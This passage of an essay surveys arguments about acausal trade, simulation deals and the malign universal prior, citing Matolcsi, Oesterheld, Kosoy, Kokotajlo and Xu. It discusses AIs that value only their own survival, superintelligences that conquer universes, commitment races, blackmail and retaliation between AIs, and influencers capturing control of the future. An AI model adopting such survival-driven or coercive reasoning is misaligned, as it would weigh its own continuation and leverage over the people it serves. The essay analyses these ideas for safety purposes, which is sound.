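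This reply is weaker for an AI that cares only about its own survival, because keeping a copy alive takes only a server. Matolcsi concedes that such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live, and he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy. Suppose these simulations reduce the chance that humans are running the test to 1 per cent. Under his terms, an AI that merely spares humans survives half of the human-run tests, so its overall chance of survival is 99.5 per cent. Handing power to a successor that shares human values would add only half a percentage point. He still expects the AI to spare people, since it would give up little by doing so.

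### An interest that all simulators share

Simulators with different values might all try to influence some decisions in the same way. Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* gives the example of choosing to hand power to an AI that serves the whole distribution of simulators' values.

Each simulator would prefer an AI that served it alone, so the shared AI is a compromise. Suppose 100 simulators have equal influence over who controls a universe. They can compete, each with a 1 per cent chance of getting all of it, or share it and get 1 per cent each for certain. Simulators that value resources linearly gain from sharing only the effort they would have spent competing. But if the value of resources grows with their square root, a guaranteed 1 per cent is worth a tenth as much as the whole universe, which is ten times the expected value of competing.

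A dominant simulator could refuse to share power. Suppose one simulator runs 60 per cent of all the oracle's copies and shows the president approving only of handing power to that simulator's own AI. The oracle will forecast 60 per cent approval for that option and at most 40 per cent for the shared AI. Matolcsi's claim is more convincing when influence is spread widely than when one universe is much simpler than the rest.

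In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct the goals of whatever will control its entire future. This decision would offer influencers the largest possible prize, so the goals would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. Xu adds that if civilisations merge their values through acausal trade, the result might include some fraction of human values. Humans would get this fraction only if the merger gave weight to people who had no influence over the decision.

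### Cooperation without a particular partner

Oesterheld proposes a form of cooperation that includes such people as long as they reason in the right way. Suppose you can produce an amount b of value by your own standards, or an amount c by the standards of each of k people, chosen at random from a group of n whose decisions all match yours. If you choose to help, everyone does, and each of the n has a k/n chance of picking you. You therefore receive

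n × (k/n) × c = kc,

and helping is better whenever kc is greater than b. When k is 1, you should help a stranger whenever you can do more for the stranger's values than for your own. Oesterheld stresses that this assumes perfect symmetry.

In a trade between two parties, each helps because it expects help from the other. Oesterheld's cooperators also help people who can never help them. He illustrates this with a long list of people who reason alike, each of whom can give the next person $5 or keep $2. The person you help can't repay you, but if you give, the person before you probably gives too. Giving is therefore the better choice as long as you don't know your position.

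The arrangement can collapse if people know their positions. The person at the top has nobody above to receive money from, so they keep the $2. The second person can predict this and does the same, and so on down the list. Updateless agents would keep giving. A civilisation that knows it lives in by far the simplest universe is like the person at the top, because it gains almost nothing from its rivals' restraint.

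To get the full benefit, Oesterheld argues, all cooperators should maximise the same combination of their values. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi narrows down what it can be. If the combination never ranks one prospect below another that every member likes no better, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum,

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where each u measures one member's values and each λ is a weight that isn't negative. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be, and even allows you to give all the weight to yourself. Oesterheld argues against favouring your own values. Suppose each of two cooperators can take 10 units or give the other 11. If both count their own values double, both take, and each ends up with 10. With impartial weights, each gets 11.

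Impartial cooperators would have no reason to compete over a forecast. If the prize is worth the same to each of them, moving it from one to another doesn't increase the total value, and the effort spent competing reduces it.

### Universes that specialise

Cooperation could also let each universe specialise in what it produces best. Suppose universe A could yield 1,000 staples or 10 paperclips, and universe B could yield 10 staples or 1,000 paperclips. If a paperclip-lover controls A and a staple-lover controls B, each gets 10 of what it wants by working alone, but 1,000 if each makes what the other wants. With many universes, a civilisation could simulate others to find out what they value, then fill its own universe with whatever it can make most efficiently for them. It might receive benefits in return from civilisations it has never helped.

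A trade can benefit both sides without maximising their combined output. Suppose B could make only 5 paperclips instead of 1,000. If a staple and a paperclip count equally, the sum is largest when both universes make only staples, which leaves the paperclip-lover with nothing. But if B makes 5 paperclips and A uses 60 per cent of its resources to make 6 more, the paperclip-lover gets 11 instead of 10. The rest of A makes 400 staples, compared with the 10 that the staple-lover could have made alone.

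Equal weights are therefore not necessarily fair. There is also no natural scale for comparing two parties' values, since multiplying all of one party's numbers by 100 doesn't change its choices but gives it 100 times as much influence on the sum. Oesterheld proposes choosing weights that give every cooperator the same gains from the compromise, after putting their values on a common scale. Civilisations that choose different scales could each think they were being impartial and still disagree about what to produce.

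Oesterheld also considers building an AI whose goal is to serve the combined values of cooperators across the multiverse. It would resemble the AI that Matolcsi's simulators want, but it would serve cooperators whether or not they run simulations. Oesterheld warns that if his theory is wrong, this would be much worse than giving an AI our own values. An AI with a sound decision theory could work out the compromise for itself, and abandon it if it found nobody to cooperate with.

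### Offers and threats

A civilisation that knows what others value also knows what they would hate, so it could threaten them as well as trade with them. Kosoy describes a threat as an attempt to change someone's incentives that the target would do better to commit in advance to ignoring. By this definition, Matolcsi's offer of ten planets is not a threat to an AI that wants planets, because an AI known to ignore such offers would never receive them.

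Suppose instead that simulators demand 10 units and threaten to do terrible damage if you refuse. Carrying out the threat would cost them 1 unit, so they gain from making it only if the chance that you give in is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent. If they can predict that you would refuse, they have no reason to threaten you. A predictable refusal doesn't protect you from simulators who would enjoy doing the damage anyway.

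Once someone has made a credible threat, a causal decision theorist will give in if doing so is less harmful to them than the threatened damage. An updateless agent can refuse because a policy of refusing makes threats less likely. Habryka thinks people's natural reactions to threats show that most people don't follow causal decision theory.

The same plan can be an offer to one agent and a threat to another. For example, an AI might care only about survival, and humans might run nine simulations of it for every real one. Under Matolcsi's terms, if the AI merely spares people, it survives in the real world and in half of the simulations, or in 5.5 cases out of 10 on average. Without the simulations, the one real AI would certainly survive.

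- An AI that cares about the number of its copies that survive gains from the plan, because 5.5 survivors are better than one.
- An AI that cares about its average chance of survival loses, because the plan reduces that chance from 100 to 55 per cent. It would do better to be the kind of AI that ignores such plans, so that nobody runs them.

This helps explain why Soares called the plan a "technical-threat" for AIs that care about experiences in proportion to how many copies have them. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed, partly for moral reasons and partly so that AIs won't treat the plan as a threat. Habryka still expected that fooling young superintelligences would lead older ones to retaliate. Matolcsi replied that he wanted to offer AIs deals that were good for them, but agreed that the danger of blackmail was a reason not to make a blanket commitment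 to acausal trade.

### Racing to commit first

If commitments protect against threats, everyone has a reason to make them early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could end in disaster. In his account, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will usually give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them drive straight at each other in a game of Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at once.

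Civilisations with no contact share no clock, so committing first can't mean committing earlier in time. The order depends instead on what each has learned about the other when it commits. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it. Others may also be predicting an agent's reasoning as it thinks, so it can't bluff and is under pressure to commit before it has thought for very long.

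*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allots, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another respectable rule for dividing gains. When the AIs eventually meet, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war.

The two rules can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose two parties divide 100 units, but the second can't use more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most that each could get, which gives the first party 66.7 and the second 33.3. If each party has committed to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7 units, more than the 100 available. Civilisations that never meet could still punish each other,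 each by filling its own universe with things the other hates.

Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence might not foresee the dangers of a commitment race in time, because the pressure to commit early could make it act before it is wise enough. An AI could also make a commitment far more binding than any human can, by rewriting its code. After learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

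*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other party until it had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends only the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating. Not simulating the other party wouldn't prevent the crash in a game of Chicken, since two drivers who can't see each other can still both throw out their steering wheels. Parties in contact could make provisional commitments and revise them after discussing them, which isolated civilisations can't do.

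This complicates Kosoy's advice to commit against blackmail before studying metacosmology. The advice makes sense because people are easier to blackmail once they know which simulators might threaten them and what those simulators want. But following it means committing while still ignorant. The safest version would be to commit only to ignoring threats, since two parties that have both done so needn't come into conflict. Parties that commit to punishing unfair demands may disagree about what is fair. Even the narrower commitment requires some way to tell a threat from hard bargaining, and Dai's doubt about whether we can bind our successors applies here too.

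### Captured universes

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that influencers who take over a universe through its reliance on the universal prior would naturally use that universe to influence the prior again. Each capture would give them another universe to transmit from, which could help them capture more. Xu thinks that, in the limit, most of the influence over any fixed version of the prior might belong to the civilisations that are simplest under that version.

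The effect may be small because a universe's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description. If a civilisation whose universe takes 100 bits to describe captures one that takes 110, its weight rises by only about 0.1 per cent. Capturing every universe with a longer description could add more, but the civilisation's weight can't exceed the total for all inhabited universes. A civilisation that starts with a quarter of that total can increase its weight at most fourfold, and one that starts with a twentieth can increase it at most 20-fold, or by about 4 bits. Xu thought the effect "might be quite strong, or might amount to nothing".

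A civilisation would gain far more by capturing a universe simpler than its own, and differences between reference machines might make this possible. Suppose its universe takes 100 bits to describe on machine A but 300 on machine B. It uses its influence over people who rely on machine A to capture their universe, which takes only 110 bits to describe on machine B. Its weight for anyone who uses machine B then rises from 2^−300 to about 2^−110. Exponential weights limit how much a civilisation can gain from capturing more complicated universes on one machine, but they don't rule out a chain of captures that moves from one machine to another. Each step would require people who use the prior to decide who controls their future, and a channel in the captured universe that is easy to describe and control.
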